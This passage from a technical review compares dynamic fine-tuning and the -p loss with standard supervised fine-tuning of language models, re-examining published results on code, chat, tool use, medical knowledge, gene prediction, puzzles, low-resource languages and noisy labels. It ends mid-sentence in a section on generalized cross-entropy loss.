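*PriFT* tests DFT on code in a setting less favourable to it. Two models were trained on 34,999 Python questions from Tulu 3, an open collection of instruction-tuning data. One was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The paper calls the other Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but this was probably an instruct version too, because it scored 78.66% on HumanEval+ before training, while Wu and colleagues measured 42.7% for the base model of that name.

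All scores below come from greedy decoding. LiveCodeBench, which collects problems from programming contests, is much harder than the other two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HumanEval+ | 82.93 | 68.29 | 60.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MBPP+ | 65.61 | 63.23 | 60.85 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench v5 | 30.45 | 22.39 | 24.32 |
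| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | LiveCodeBench v6 | 28.34 | 21.52 | 23.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval+ | 78.66 | 70.12 | 70.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | MBPP+ | 63.49 | 66.67 | 65.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench v5 | 21.25 | 17.05 | 12.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 20.47 | 16.02 | 12.13 |

DFT does worse than SFT in five of the eight comparisons, ties in one and does better in two. It averages 42.19 on the Qwen3 model, against 43.86 for SFT, and 40.08 on the Coder model, against 42.46 for SFT. Both methods leave both models with lower averages than they had before training.

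The two LiveCodeBench rows for each model are probably not independent. The scores correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 880 and 1,055, the sizes of the benchmark's fifth and sixth cumulative releases, so the later test seems to contain the earlier one. If only the later version is counted, SFT still leads DFT by an average of 2.9 points on the Qwen3 model and 1.7 on the Coder model.

LiveCodeBench has enough problems for its individual results to be informative, but they conflict. On version 6, DFT solved 18 more problems than SFT with the Qwen3 model but 41 fewer with the Coder model. The larger difference is less likely to be noise. It also counts against the idea that DFT works best on subjects where a model is already strong, since the Coder model specializes in programming.

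The simplest explanation for the losses under both methods is that the original models were already better at coding than training on this data could make them. Their developers had trained them extensively after pretraining, and one pass over 35,000 examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ may have undone some of that work. DFT did less damage than standard fine-tuning on LiveCodeBench with the Qwen3 model, but not on the other tests. One might have expected less damage on all of them, since DFT largely ignores tokens to which the model assigns a low probability.

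DFT's feedback loop, in which likely tokens gain weight as they become likelier, may be part of the reason. When *PriFT* computed the same weights once from the original model, the averages were 55.25 for the Qwen3 model and 42.98 for the Coder model, both above SFT. A version of DFT that penalizes drift from the original model averaged 47.60 and 45.27, respectively. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which introduced the drift penalty, also reports that its method beats SFT and DFT on code generation. So giving unlikely tokens less weight doesn't seem harmful in itself, even on these instruct models.

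### Chat responses from models of different sizes

UltraFeedback is a general instruction dataset, but Wu and colleagues used it only to test coding. Li and colleagues tested instruction following more directly. They trained three Qwen2.5 base models on about 140,000 examples from Magpie and EvoInstruct, two public datasets of varied and often complex requests. They trained each model once with the standard loss and once with −p.

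They then compared the two versions of each model on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. The benchmark normally compares a model with a fixed reference model, but here they compared the −p model directly with the SFT model. Judges tend to prefer longer responses, so the benchmark also provides a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long.

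| Model | Length-controlled win rate of −p | Plain win rate of −p | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.6% | 49.0% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% | 57.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The −p objective loses on the smallest model, roughly ties on the middle one and wins on the largest. The two win rates are within a point of each other for every model, so differences in response length don't explain the pattern. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 3B and 14B results are both too far from 50% to be explained by the choice of prompts. They could still depend on the training run, since each model was trained only once with each loss.

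Li and colleagues attribute this to model capability. They argue that a larger model predicts more reliably what a good response looks like, so it benefits more from a loss that relies on those predictions. But their appendix shows that the learning rate also fell, by a factor of 25 between the 3B and 7B models and by another factor of 2 between the 7B and 14B models, although they describe the experiment as changing only the size of the base model.

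The first step of the trend is very hard to interpret because the 3B model's learning rate was 25 times as high as the 7B model's. The 3B model's poor result with −p might come from that high learning rate rather than from its small size. A low learning rate could also push the win rate towards 50% by keeping the two versions of a model similar.

The batch size also fell from 8 to 4 to 2 as the models got larger. These may be only the number of examples the hardware processed at once, rather than the number used for each update. If they are the full batch sizes, the larger models got more updates, which would partly offset their lower learning rates. Even then, the learning rate summed over all updates would be about 12 times as high for the 3B model as for the 7B model.

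The step from 7B to 14B is better evidence that size has an effect, because the win rate rose by 7.9 points even though the total amount of training in this sense was either equal or differed by a factor of 2. A convincing test would compare all three models at several shared learning rates, or with the rate tuned separately for each model and loss.

A win rate between two fine-tuned models also doesn't measure how good either one is. A 57.5% win rate could mean that −p produced an excellent assistant, or that both losses produced mediocre ones and −p did slightly less harm. The judge may also reward tone and presentation rather than correct instruction following. The result covers only English-centred data, and −p did much worse in languages that the models barely know.

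### Tool use and checkable instructions

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested tool use by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples from ToolAlpaca, a collection of simulated requests that require software tools. They tried four learning rates, each with one and two passes through the data. The scores are accuracy in percent.

| Learning rate | SFT, one pass | DFT, one pass | SFT, two passes | DFT, two passes |
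|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 61.9 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.9 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 62.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 67.0 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 62.9 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.0 | 65.0 | 69.2 | 67.0 |

DFT scores higher than SFT with the three least aggressive training settings and lower with the other five. SFT's score rises fairly steadily as training becomes more aggressive, while DFT's has no clear trend. DFT's best score is 67.0, compared with 69.2 for SFT.

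This is roughly what one would expect if the task requires an unfamiliar format. Sabbaghi and colleagues note that the ToolAlpaca examples use a specialized format far from what the model would normally write. DFT gives little weight to the unlikely tokens in such a format, as it did with the "think" tags in the same group's reasoning experiment, while SFT keeps training the model to produce them.

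However, the scores mostly differ by multiples of about one point, which suggests that the test has only about 100 requests. The best SFT and DFT scores would then differ by about two requests. SFT's consistent lead at the higher learning rates is stronger evidence than any single score, but all eight comparisons use the same model and the same small test. These comparisons are also weak evidence about agents that carry out long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil every later step.

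Sabbaghi and colleagues also ran IFEval on these models. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that software can check, such as a minimum word count. They used it to measure how much of the original model's ability survived training on something else, so the results don't show how well DFT would teach instruction following.

After tool-use training, IFEval scores averaged 67.1 with DFT and 65.5 with SFT, and DFT scored higher in seven of the eight settings. After similar training on chemistry questions, the averages were 68.5 with DFT and 68.1 with SFT, and each scored higher in five of the ten settings. The two losses preserved coding ability about equally well. After the chemistry training, HumanEval scores averaged 82.4 with both losses, and after the tool-use training they averaged 78.7 with DFT and 79.5 with SFT.

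DFT has a small IFEval advantage after tool-use training partly because it learned less of the new task. Comparing models with equal tool-use accuracy is fairer and gives mixed results. At 66.0% accuracy, the DFT model scored 71.9 on IFEval and the SFT model scored 68.2. At 67.0%, the DFT model scored 60.6 and the two SFT models scored 62.7 and 62.5.

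## Does rescaling help a model learn facts?

DFT has usually done worse than standard SFT on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. But the gap varies a lot, and in one medical experiment DFT outperformed SFT after longer training. Most of these experiments measure recall or reasoning rather than whether the model learned the facts in its training data.

### The result on Natural Questions

The best-known negative result comes from Wu and colleagues, who proposed DFT. They fine-tuned a model on Natural Questions, a set of real users' factual questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They call the experiment exploratory, and the short section describing it doesn't name the model. If they used the standard test set of 3,610 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Chance could then explain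 DFT's 1.1-point drop from the original model's score, but not the 6.5-point gap between DFT and SFT.

They attribute this to DFT weighting the training data by the model's confidence, which tends to reinforce the model's existing predictions. They add that DFT may also work poorly for hard examples and underrepresented subjects for the same reason.

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 98% chance of being the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 2%, and a training example has the right answer. The gradient on the logit for "Canberra" is 0.98 under NLL and about 0.02 under DFT. Both losses push "Canberra" up and "Sydney" down, but DFT corrects the error very slowly. With plain gradient descent on these two logits, DFT needs about 12 times as many small updates as NLL to bring "Canberra" to 50%. If "Canberra" starts at 0.01%, DFT needs nearly 1,000 times as many. But going from 50% to 90% takes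 only 1.3 times as many. Real training is more complicated because tokens share parameters and AdamW rescales the gradients, but DFT should clearly be much better at strengthening half-known facts than at teaching unknown ones.

The reinforcement comes from other examples, where the demonstration matches the model's first choice. DFT's feedback loop on those examples makes the model more confident in its first choices in general, which can include wrong first choices on other questions.

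### Recall, learning and reasoning

A model may fail a factual question because it never learned the fact. It may also know the answer but give it too little probability or write it in a form that the grading software rejects, and both of these are failures of recall. If it knows every relevant fact but combines them badly, the failure is one of reasoning.

Testing whether fine-tuning taught a model new facts requires questions about facts that appear in the training data and that the model didn't know before. Most test questions in Natural Questions don't qualify, because they cover different facts from the training questions, and learning who wrote one novel doesn't help a model answer who wrote another. Some facts appear in both sets, but much of SFT's 5.4-point gain probably comes from better recall of facts the model already knew or from better-formed answers.

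This makes DFT's failure more puzzling, since half-known facts are the ones it should handle well. The style of the answers may be the cause. Natural Questions answers are often just a name or a date, and a model that tends to answer in full sentences will give the first word of such an answer a low probability, even when it has learned the fact. DFT would then be slow to teach the short form, as it was with the "think" tags in the experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it on Natural Questions.

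### Medical questions and the length of training

The experiments in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained LLaMA-2-7B on different amounts of data from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions. LLaMA-2-7B is an older model, so it is less likely to have seen similar questions in earlier supervised training. One example question is about what type of therapy the drug disulfiram is. The response explains how the drug makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, describes some alternatives, and ends with the letter of the correct option. Most of the training tokens are therefore medical prose rather than answer letters.

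The tests were the MedMCQA test set, MedQA (another set of medical exam questions) and the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 31.38% on these tests, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

*PriFT* later repeated the experiment with 100,000 examples but made one pass through the data instead of three. The table orders the runs by approximate number of updates, calculated from the batch size of 64 that both papers used.

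| Source | Examples | Passes | Updates | SFT | DFT | DFT lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 10,000 | 3 | 470 | 33.37 | 29.19 | −4.2 |
| *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 30,000 | 3 | 1,410 | 36.02 | 33.14 | −2.9 |
| *PriFT* | 100,000 | 1 | 1,560 | 33.52 | 31.59 | −1.9 |
| *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* | 100,000 | 3 | 4,690 | 35.71 | 38.06 | +2.3 |

DFT makes the model worse with 10,000 examples but beats SFT on all three tests with 100,000 examples and three passes, so it does not always fail on knowledge.

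The total number of updates fits the reversal better than the amount of data or the number of passes, neither of which can explain it alone. DFT trailed SFT in the *PriFT* run with the same 100,000 examples, and also in two of the three runs with three passes. DFT learns unlikely tokens slowly at first and faster later, as their weights grow, while SFT learns them early and then has less to gain. Between 30,000 and 100,000 examples, SFT's score fell by 0.3 points while DFT's rose by 4.9.

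*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* explains DFT's poor result with 10,000 examples differently. It reports that DFT moved the model's output distribution much further from the original than SFT did, and attributes the instability to this drift. Drift may well have contributed, but it doesn't easily explain why DFT improved with longer training, which gives a model more time to drift.

The reversal could also be partly noise. For DFT with 10,000 examples, the same paper reports an average of 29.19 in two tables and 25.97 in two others, without explaining the difference. That 3.2-point gap is larger than DFT's lead over SFT with 100,000 examples. The upward trend in DFT's scores is probably real, because it spans almost 9 points, but it would take repeated runs to show that DFT overtakes SFT.

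Results on larger models are even harder to interpret. These runs all used 10,000 examples.

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 31.38 | 33.37 | 29.19 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 53.30 | 41.56 | 42.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.27 | 60.02 | 45.67 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.50 | 68.14 | 55.99 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.92 | 33.84 | 71.58 |

DFT lowers the scores of all five models, and SFT lowers the scores of three. Which loss does better varies from model to model, with no clear relation to size. SFT drops the 72B model from 72.92 to 33.84. The learning rate may have been too high for that model, or training may have damaged the way it gives answers. Both explanations seem more plausible than 470 updates erasing most of its medical knowledge. The 32B model starts almost 9 points below the 7B model, which also suggests a problem with answer format. The table is better evidence that this training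 recipe was unreliable on large models than that either loss is better at teaching medicine.

### Is medical reasoning really a tie?

Li and colleagues tested medical reasoning by training four base models on m23k, a set of 23,000 medical questions with worked-out reasoning, and evaluating each model on ten benchmarks. They concluded that the standard loss and −p perform about equally well, with differences "well within statistical variation". The averages in the table are theirs. The last two columns count the benchmarks on which each loss leads.

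| Model | Before | NLL | −p | NLL leads | −p leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.48 | 37.99 | 36.29 | 8 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.59 | 35.13 | 35.02 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 | 3 | 5 |

NLL and −p seem tied on the Qwen models. On the LLaMA models, NLL scores higher in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the averages look close largely because of GPQA, a small benchmark of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, −p leads by 14.1 points on the 3B model and 12.8 on the 8B. But every GPQA score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 78, so these leads amount to 11 and 10 questions. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 7 points.

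The averages in the paper differ from the simple means of the ten benchmark scores. When simple means are used, NLL leads by 2.2 points on the 3B model and 1.1 on the 8B. Leaving out GPQA raises these leads to 4.1 and 2.6.

NLL's largest leads are 10.4 and 10.1 points, both on the four-option version of MedBullets, a set of clinical questions. The scores are consistent with a test of 308 questions, which would make the standard error of each difference about 4 points. On the 3B model, NLL also leads by 3.2 points on MedMCQA. The usual evaluation set for MedMCQA has about 4,200 questions, which would make the standard error about 1 point. Li and colleagues trained each model once with each loss, so differences between training runs could account for some of these leads. Even so, NLL probably has a small advantage on the LLaMA models.

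The choice of loss matters far less than fine-tuning itself. LLaMA-3.1-8B more than doubled its average with either loss. It had scored below random guessing on several of the multiple-choice tests, so much of the improvement, as in mathematics, probably comes from learning to give a usable answer. This is consistent with the Natural Questions result. A long worked solution contains many tokens the model can already predict, so training with −p still has plenty to work with, whereas in a one-word answer the unfamiliar fact may be almost all there is to learn.

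### Predicting how drugs affect genes

The most consistent evidence against DFT in a knowledge-heavy field comes from Tang and colleagues, who propose an alternative called Balanced Fine-Tuning. They trained models on about 48,500 examples written by other language models, mostly from summaries of what individual genes and proteins do. They tested the models inside VCWorld, a system that predicts whether a drug will raise, lower or not change a gene's activity in a given type of cancer cell. The gene summaries don't contain these answers, so the task mainly requires reasoning with biological knowledge.

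DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 40% before fine-tuning, 56% after SFT and 49% after DFT. DFT trailed SFT on all five types of cell, by 4 to 10 points. Unlike the medical experiments, this one repeated the training, and over three runs SFT scored between 54.1% and 57.8% and DFT between 46.6% and 50.8%, so DFT's best run was worse than SFT's worst. SFT also led by 5 points on both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

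The source of the training text doesn't seem to explain the gap. Tang and colleagues also trained the 70B model directly on the human-written gene summaries, and SFT still outscored DFT, 53.1% to 47.2%. A round of GRPO after the original fine-tuning lowered both scores, to 48.6% for SFT and 42.0% for DFT, so DFT still trailed.

DFT improved on the original model by 9 points, so the model still learned something useful. Its statements also weren't noticeably less accurate than the SFT model's. Tang and colleagues extracted claims from 20 answers about lung cancer and compared them with biomedical databases. Of the claims that could be checked, the databases supported 71.3% from the SFT model and 68.9% from the DFT model. With only about 200 checkable claims from each model, that difference is well within sampling error.

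Another test comes closer to recall. The fine-tuned models wrote descriptions of genes that weren't in the fine-tuning data, and a separate program used the descriptions to predict the genes' properties. The DFT model's descriptions led to worse predictions than the SFT model's on all six tasks, but only by about 0.02 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the genes were new to fine-tuning, this suggests that the DFT model was slightly worse at recalling what it had learned earlier, or at describing it in useful detail.

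### Which unlikely tokens carry the knowledge?

If DFT does badly on factual tasks because it neglects unlikely tokens, training on those tokens should help. *PriFT* tested this with LLaMA-2-7B and 10,000 MedMCQA examples. Training on only the more likely half of the tokens lowered the average score from 31.40 to 27.32. Training on only the less likely half raised it to 33.78, slightly above the 33.37 from training on all of them. Li and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where training on the most likely tenth of the tokens gave better results than training on the full solutions.

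In the same experiment, however, computing DFT's weights once from the original model raised the score to 35.81, better than SFT. Unlikely tokens seem to matter for medical questions, but giving them less weight isn't always harmful. DFT's feedback loop may hurt the score more than the lower weights themselves do.

To see what the unlikely tokens are, Tang and colleagues divided biomedical articles into overlapping windows of 256 tokens. In sparse windows, the unlikely tokens are scattered among tokens the model predicts well. In dense windows, they make up at least 30% of the text and include an unbroken run of at least 16. Labelling software identified 12.5% of the unlikely tokens in sparse windows as biomedical terms, compared with 60.9% in dense ones. Human annotations of a separate set of 97 articles showed almost the same contrast. In solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, the share of biomedical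 terms stayed near 3% in both kinds of window. This rules out a quirk of the software as the cause of the contrast, but it doesn't show whether dense windows in mathematics contain important mathematical ideas.

They then trained the 70B model with DFT but restored chosen tokens to full weight. The scores are VCWorld accuracy in percent.

| Tokens restored to full weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (DFT) | 49.0 |
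| Those in sparse windows | 50.8 |
| All (SFT) | 56.2 |
| A random set, as large as the dense one | 57.1 |
| Those in dense windows | 67.4 |

Restoring the dense windows helped much more than restoring the same number of tokens at random, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training harder on more of the text. Restoring only the dense windows also beat restoring everything by 11 points, which suggests that some unlikely tokens are noise even in biomedical writing. DFT suppresses a rare gene name as strongly as an equally unlikely choice of wording, so suppressing noise could explain its success in mathematics while losing knowledge could explain its failures in biology.

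## Does the model's prior knowledge of a task predict whether rescaling helps?

Prior knowledge predicts the extreme cases fairly well. Rescaling usually helps on mathematics, where models can already predict most of the training text, and fails on tasks whose training text they can hardly predict. But the benefit also depends on errors in the training labels. In the main theorem behind rescaling, and in an experiment that kept the model fixed, rescaling beats standard fine-tuning only when some of the labels are wrong.

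### The continuum and its proxy

Li and colleagues call their hypothesis the model-capability continuum. At the strong end, where the base model has good prior knowledge of the task, −p should beat NLL. At the weak end, where it has almost none, NLL should beat −p. In the middle, neither loss should have a consistent advantage.

They place tasks on the continuum partly by how much relevant text the pretraining data contained. They also use a numerical proxy, the mean probability the base model gives to the tokens of the training responses. Computing it takes one pass through the data before training starts.

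| Training data | Mean token probability before training | Better loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | −p |
| Medical reasoning | 0.50 to 0.59 | Close, with NLL slightly ahead on LLaMA models |
| Text-art puzzles | 0.01 to 0.07 | NLL |

These tasks differ in decoding method as well as in how familiar they are to the model. Li and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers at temperature 1.0 but used greedy decoding for medicine and the puzzles. Sampling at 1.0 greatly increases the advantage of −p on mathematics, so some of the contrast in the table probably comes from decoding.

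The tasks also differ in how closely a response has to match the demonstration. A mathematics solution can take many forms, and only its final answer affects the score. In a puzzle, the response is essentially the answer, so every token affects the score. Neglecting unlikely tokens would therefore do more harm on the puzzles even if the model knew both tasks equally well.

### Text-art puzzles

Each puzzle shows a word in large letters drawn with keyboard characters, and the model has to read it. Li and colleagues generated 40,000 puzzles for training and 20,000 for testing. They measured exact matches and Jaro–Winkler similarity, which gives partial credit for answers that resemble the right one. Both scores run from 0 to 100. No model solved any puzzles before training.

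| Model | Exact match, NLL | Exact match, −p | Similarity before | Similarity, NLL | Similarity, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.08 | 0.00 | 41.89 | 44.39 | 2.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 0.00 | 30.17 | 43.59 | 10.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 35.32 | 32.98 | 8.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 | 44.92 | 82.48 | 10.15 |

None of the models learned to solve puzzles when trained with −p, and their answers became much less similar to the right ones than before training. NLL clearly worked only on Qwen2.5-7B, which also had the highest mean token probability of the four (0.07, versus 0.01 for the others). The other three solved about 1% of the puzzles after training with NLL, so they didn't really learn the task with either loss.

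Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran this experiment in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* and got a very different result for NLL. Their Qwen2.5-7B model scored 0.78% with NLL, compared with 35.20% in the original experiment, and again 0% with −p. If the test had 128 puzzles, which would fit their scores, the model trained with NLL solved one, whereas 35.20% would be about 45. The choice of test puzzles can't explain such a large difference, so some training setting probably does. Two losses that also account for the model's overall uncertainty reached 43% and 48%, so the task was learnable in their setup.

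The failure of −p is therefore easier to reproduce than the success of NLL. In the rerun, −p again gave lower similarity than NLL on all four models, by 6 to 33 points. The advantage of −p on tasks where the model has strong prior knowledge was also reproduced. On the same four mathematics models that Li and colleagues used, −p beat NLL by 3.5 to 15.3 points.

### Low-resource languages

Puzzles made of keyboard characters are an artificial test, so Li and colleagues also trained models on about 95,000 examples in seven languages that are rare in pretraining data: Marathi, Telugu, Nepali, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They tested the models on MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in many languages. The scores are percentages averaged over the seven languages.

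| Model | Before | NLL | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |

NLL leads in all 14 combinations of model and language, by margins from 0.2 points for Qwen on Wolof to 10.8 for LLaMA on Telugu. But −p does much better here than on the puzzles, and improves on the untrained model in 12 of the 14.

Most of these questions have ten options, so random guessing would score at least 10%. Both models scored below that before training, which suggests they often failed to give a usable answer. Even after training with NLL, they were only a few points above chance. Some of the gap between NLL and −p may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format, which models trained with −p have also been slow to learn in other experiments.

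Li and colleagues don't report the mean token probability for this dataset. They call the languages weak because the models had seen little text in them and scored badly. The mean token probability might still be high, because tokenizers tend to split words in scripts such as Telugu into many small pieces, and the later pieces of a word can be easy to predict even for a model that performs poorly in the language.

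### Why learning stalls

NLL and −p belong to the family of losses (1 − p^α)/α. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes NLL. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as −p. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit has size p^α(1 − p), so a larger α gives less weight to unlikely tokens.

| α | Gradient size at p = 0.01 | Gradient size at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NLL) | 0.99 | 0.10 |
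| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 1 (−p) | 0.0099 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.03 |

When Li and colleagues varied α between 0.1 and 10, Qwen2.5-7B did best on the puzzles at 0.1 and got worse quickly as α approached 1. On mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose until α was about 1 and then stayed roughly level. Moving from NLL towards −p therefore made performance progressively worse on the puzzles and better on mathematics.

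The failure on the puzzles comes from the few tokens that are already likely, which dominate the gradient under −p. Small gradients alone don't explain it, because AdamW mostly cancels a uniform shrinkage. Suppose an answer has four tokens at p = 0.001, which spell the word, and an end marker at p = 0.5. By the same rough measure as before, the end marker supplies 11% of the total gradient under NLL and 98% under −p. A model trained with −p would therefore learn mostly when to stop writing and very little about reading the letters.

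The scores in the table fit this explanation. After training with −p, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both have a similarity score of 10.15, although they come from different developers and started 15 points apart. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, but it would also happen if both models had learned to give the same answer to every puzzle.

Li and colleagues also measured the mean probability of the training tokens after fine-tuning. On the puzzles, it was higher with NLL than with −p, even though −p is meant to maximize it. So the model trained with −p failed to learn the training puzzles, rather than learning them and then generalizing badly.

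The result may depend on the length of training, as it did in the medical experiments. Li and colleagues trained on the puzzles for only one pass. More passes, or a short first stage with NLL, might have made −p work, but they didn't test either.

### Does the gain grow with knowledge within one subject?

Mathematics and puzzles differ in many ways, so comparisons within one subject are a better test. Li and colleagues trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same mathematics data. The advantage of −p was modest for the smallest model and grew with each increase in size. They found a similar trend in chat responses, but there the larger models were also trained with much lower learning rates.

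The mathematics sweep has a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues trained the 3B and 7B models with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but lowered it to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the 14B model and 10⁻⁵ for the 32B model to keep training stable. Learning rate therefore doesn't confound the comparison between the 3B and 7B models.

As with the Llama results, gaps in percentage points can mislead, because the same improvement in the odds adds fewer points when a model's score is very low. Li and colleagues plot the gaps without listing the underlying scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the trend comes from this effect.

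The paper also doesn't report the mean token probabilities of these models, so the sweep tests the hypothesis about capability but not the use of mean token probability as a proxy for it. Where the paper does report this proxy, it is too coarse to predict the size of the gain from −p. All four models in the main mathematics experiment averaged close to 0.8, but their gains ranged from 4.1 to 15.8 points.

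The share of training tokens with a probability above 0.55 predicts the gains slightly better. It was 72.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B (a gain of 4.1 points), 76.7% for DeepSeekMath-7B (8.0 points), 80.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (15.8 points) and 81.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (13.8 points). The two Qwen models had both the highest shares and the largest gains. Four models are too few to show that this measure works in general.

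In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of general and reasoning data from Tulu 3, then tested the resulting models on both kinds of task. On mathematics, −p scored 13.1 and NLL 9.7. On the general benchmarks, −p scored 33.4 and NLL 34.8. The base model and training data were the same throughout, so the reversal must come from the tasks or how they were scored. The gap on the general benchmarks is small, though, and each loss had only one training run.

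The main exceptions come from instruct models, such as the Qwen coding model in *PriFT*. It solved most of the HumanEval+ problems before training, so its prior knowledge of the task should count as strong, yet DFT did worse than SFT.

### What the gradient-flow theorem shows

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about the two ends of the continuum. It compares how quickly each loss improves the model at the very start of training. The measure of success is the chance that a token sampled from the model is the true next token. The proof depends on several simplifying assumptions:

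- At the weak end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability.
- At the strong end, the probabilities of the true token and the training token add up to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases.
- Targets are one-hot, meaning that each position has exactly one true token and one training token. The training token may be wrong.
- Training can change every logit independently and with equal ease.

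Under these assumptions, −p improves the model faster than NLL at the strong end, and NLL improves it faster at the weak end. This result also requires the share of wrong training tokens at the strong end to be above a certain threshold, a condition that appears only in the full statement in the appendix.

This is because, as one step of the proof shows, training on any single token with −p changes the model's success at exactly p times the rate that NLL does. If the token is correct, both losses increase success, and NLL does so faster whatever the value of p. If the token is wrong and the model already favours the right one, both losses reduce success, but −p does so more slowly. Any advantage of −p over NLL must therefore come from the wrong tokens.

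The table shows how fast each loss changes the probability of the true token when a model gives that token 80% and one wrong token 20%.

| Training token | NLL | −p |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.064 | +0.051 |
| Wrong | −0.256 | −0.051 |

With no wrong tokens, NLL improves the model 25% faster than −p. The two losses do equally well when about 6% of the training tokens are wrong, and −p is better above that. When the model has little prior knowledge of the task, a wrong token does almost no harm, because raising its probability lowers the correct token's probability only slightly. NLL is then faster unless nearly every training token is wrong.

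The comparison assumes that both losses use the same learning rate, which favors NLL because its gradients are larger. Optimizers like AdamW remove much of that advantage. If both losses took steps of equal length and every training token were correct, −p would do at least as well as NLL at both ends of the range of prior knowledge, because its gradient would point in the direction that improves success fastest. With perfectly uniform predictions, the two gradients would point in the same direction. Whether the losses share a learning rate or a step length, their ranking reverses between the two ends only if some training tokens are wrong.

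The theorem also covers only the first instant of training, so it can't show which loss gives the better final model. It doesn't account for −p gradually concentrating on likely tokens or for NLL possibly overfitting. It is better support for the claim that −p protects a good model from bad labels than for the claim that −p suits strong models in general.

### Same models, different labels

Li and colleagues separated knowledge from label quality in an experiment on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on about 5,000 questions, first with the original labels and then with some made wrong. Both models scored above 80% before training. The scores below are accuracy on 500 test questions.

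| Model | Training labels | NLL | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean | 91.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Noisy | 27.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Clean | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Noisy | 27.0 | 91.6 |

NLL does better with clean labels, and −p does far better with noisy ones. Li and colleagues present this as further evidence for the continuum, calling the clean case "model-weak" and the noisy case "model-strong". But the models and questions are the same in both cases, so the models' prior knowledge can't have changed. "Model-weak" also doesn't fit a model that answers more than 80% of the questions correctly before training.

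Label noise explains this experiment much better than capability does. The paper's proxy for capability is the mean probability the model gives the training labels, and wrong labels lower it. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.82 and each of the three wrong answers 0.06. If 20% of the training labels become wrong, the mean falls from 0.82 to about 0.67. The proxy would place the noisy data closer to the weak end, where NLL should do better, but −p does better.

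However, the size of NLL's collapse is suspicious. With noisy labels, it scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues describe the noise as small but don't give a rate. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random, the right answer would still be by far the most common label for any kind of question, and a model trained with NLL should usually still choose it. Either the noise was heavier or more systematic than the description suggests, or training became unstable. The result shows that −p can be far more robust, but it gives developers little idea of how much noise would justify switching.

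### Is label noise enough on its own?

Researchers studied the same loss for noisy labels long before DFT. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the family of losses that Li and colleagues use, as a compromise between NLL and mean absolute error. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, mean absolute error is 2 − 2p, so its gradient is twice that of −p.

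The loss has an attractive property. Suppose there are c possible labels, and a fraction η of the training labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other options. The expected value of 1 − p under the noisy labels is then

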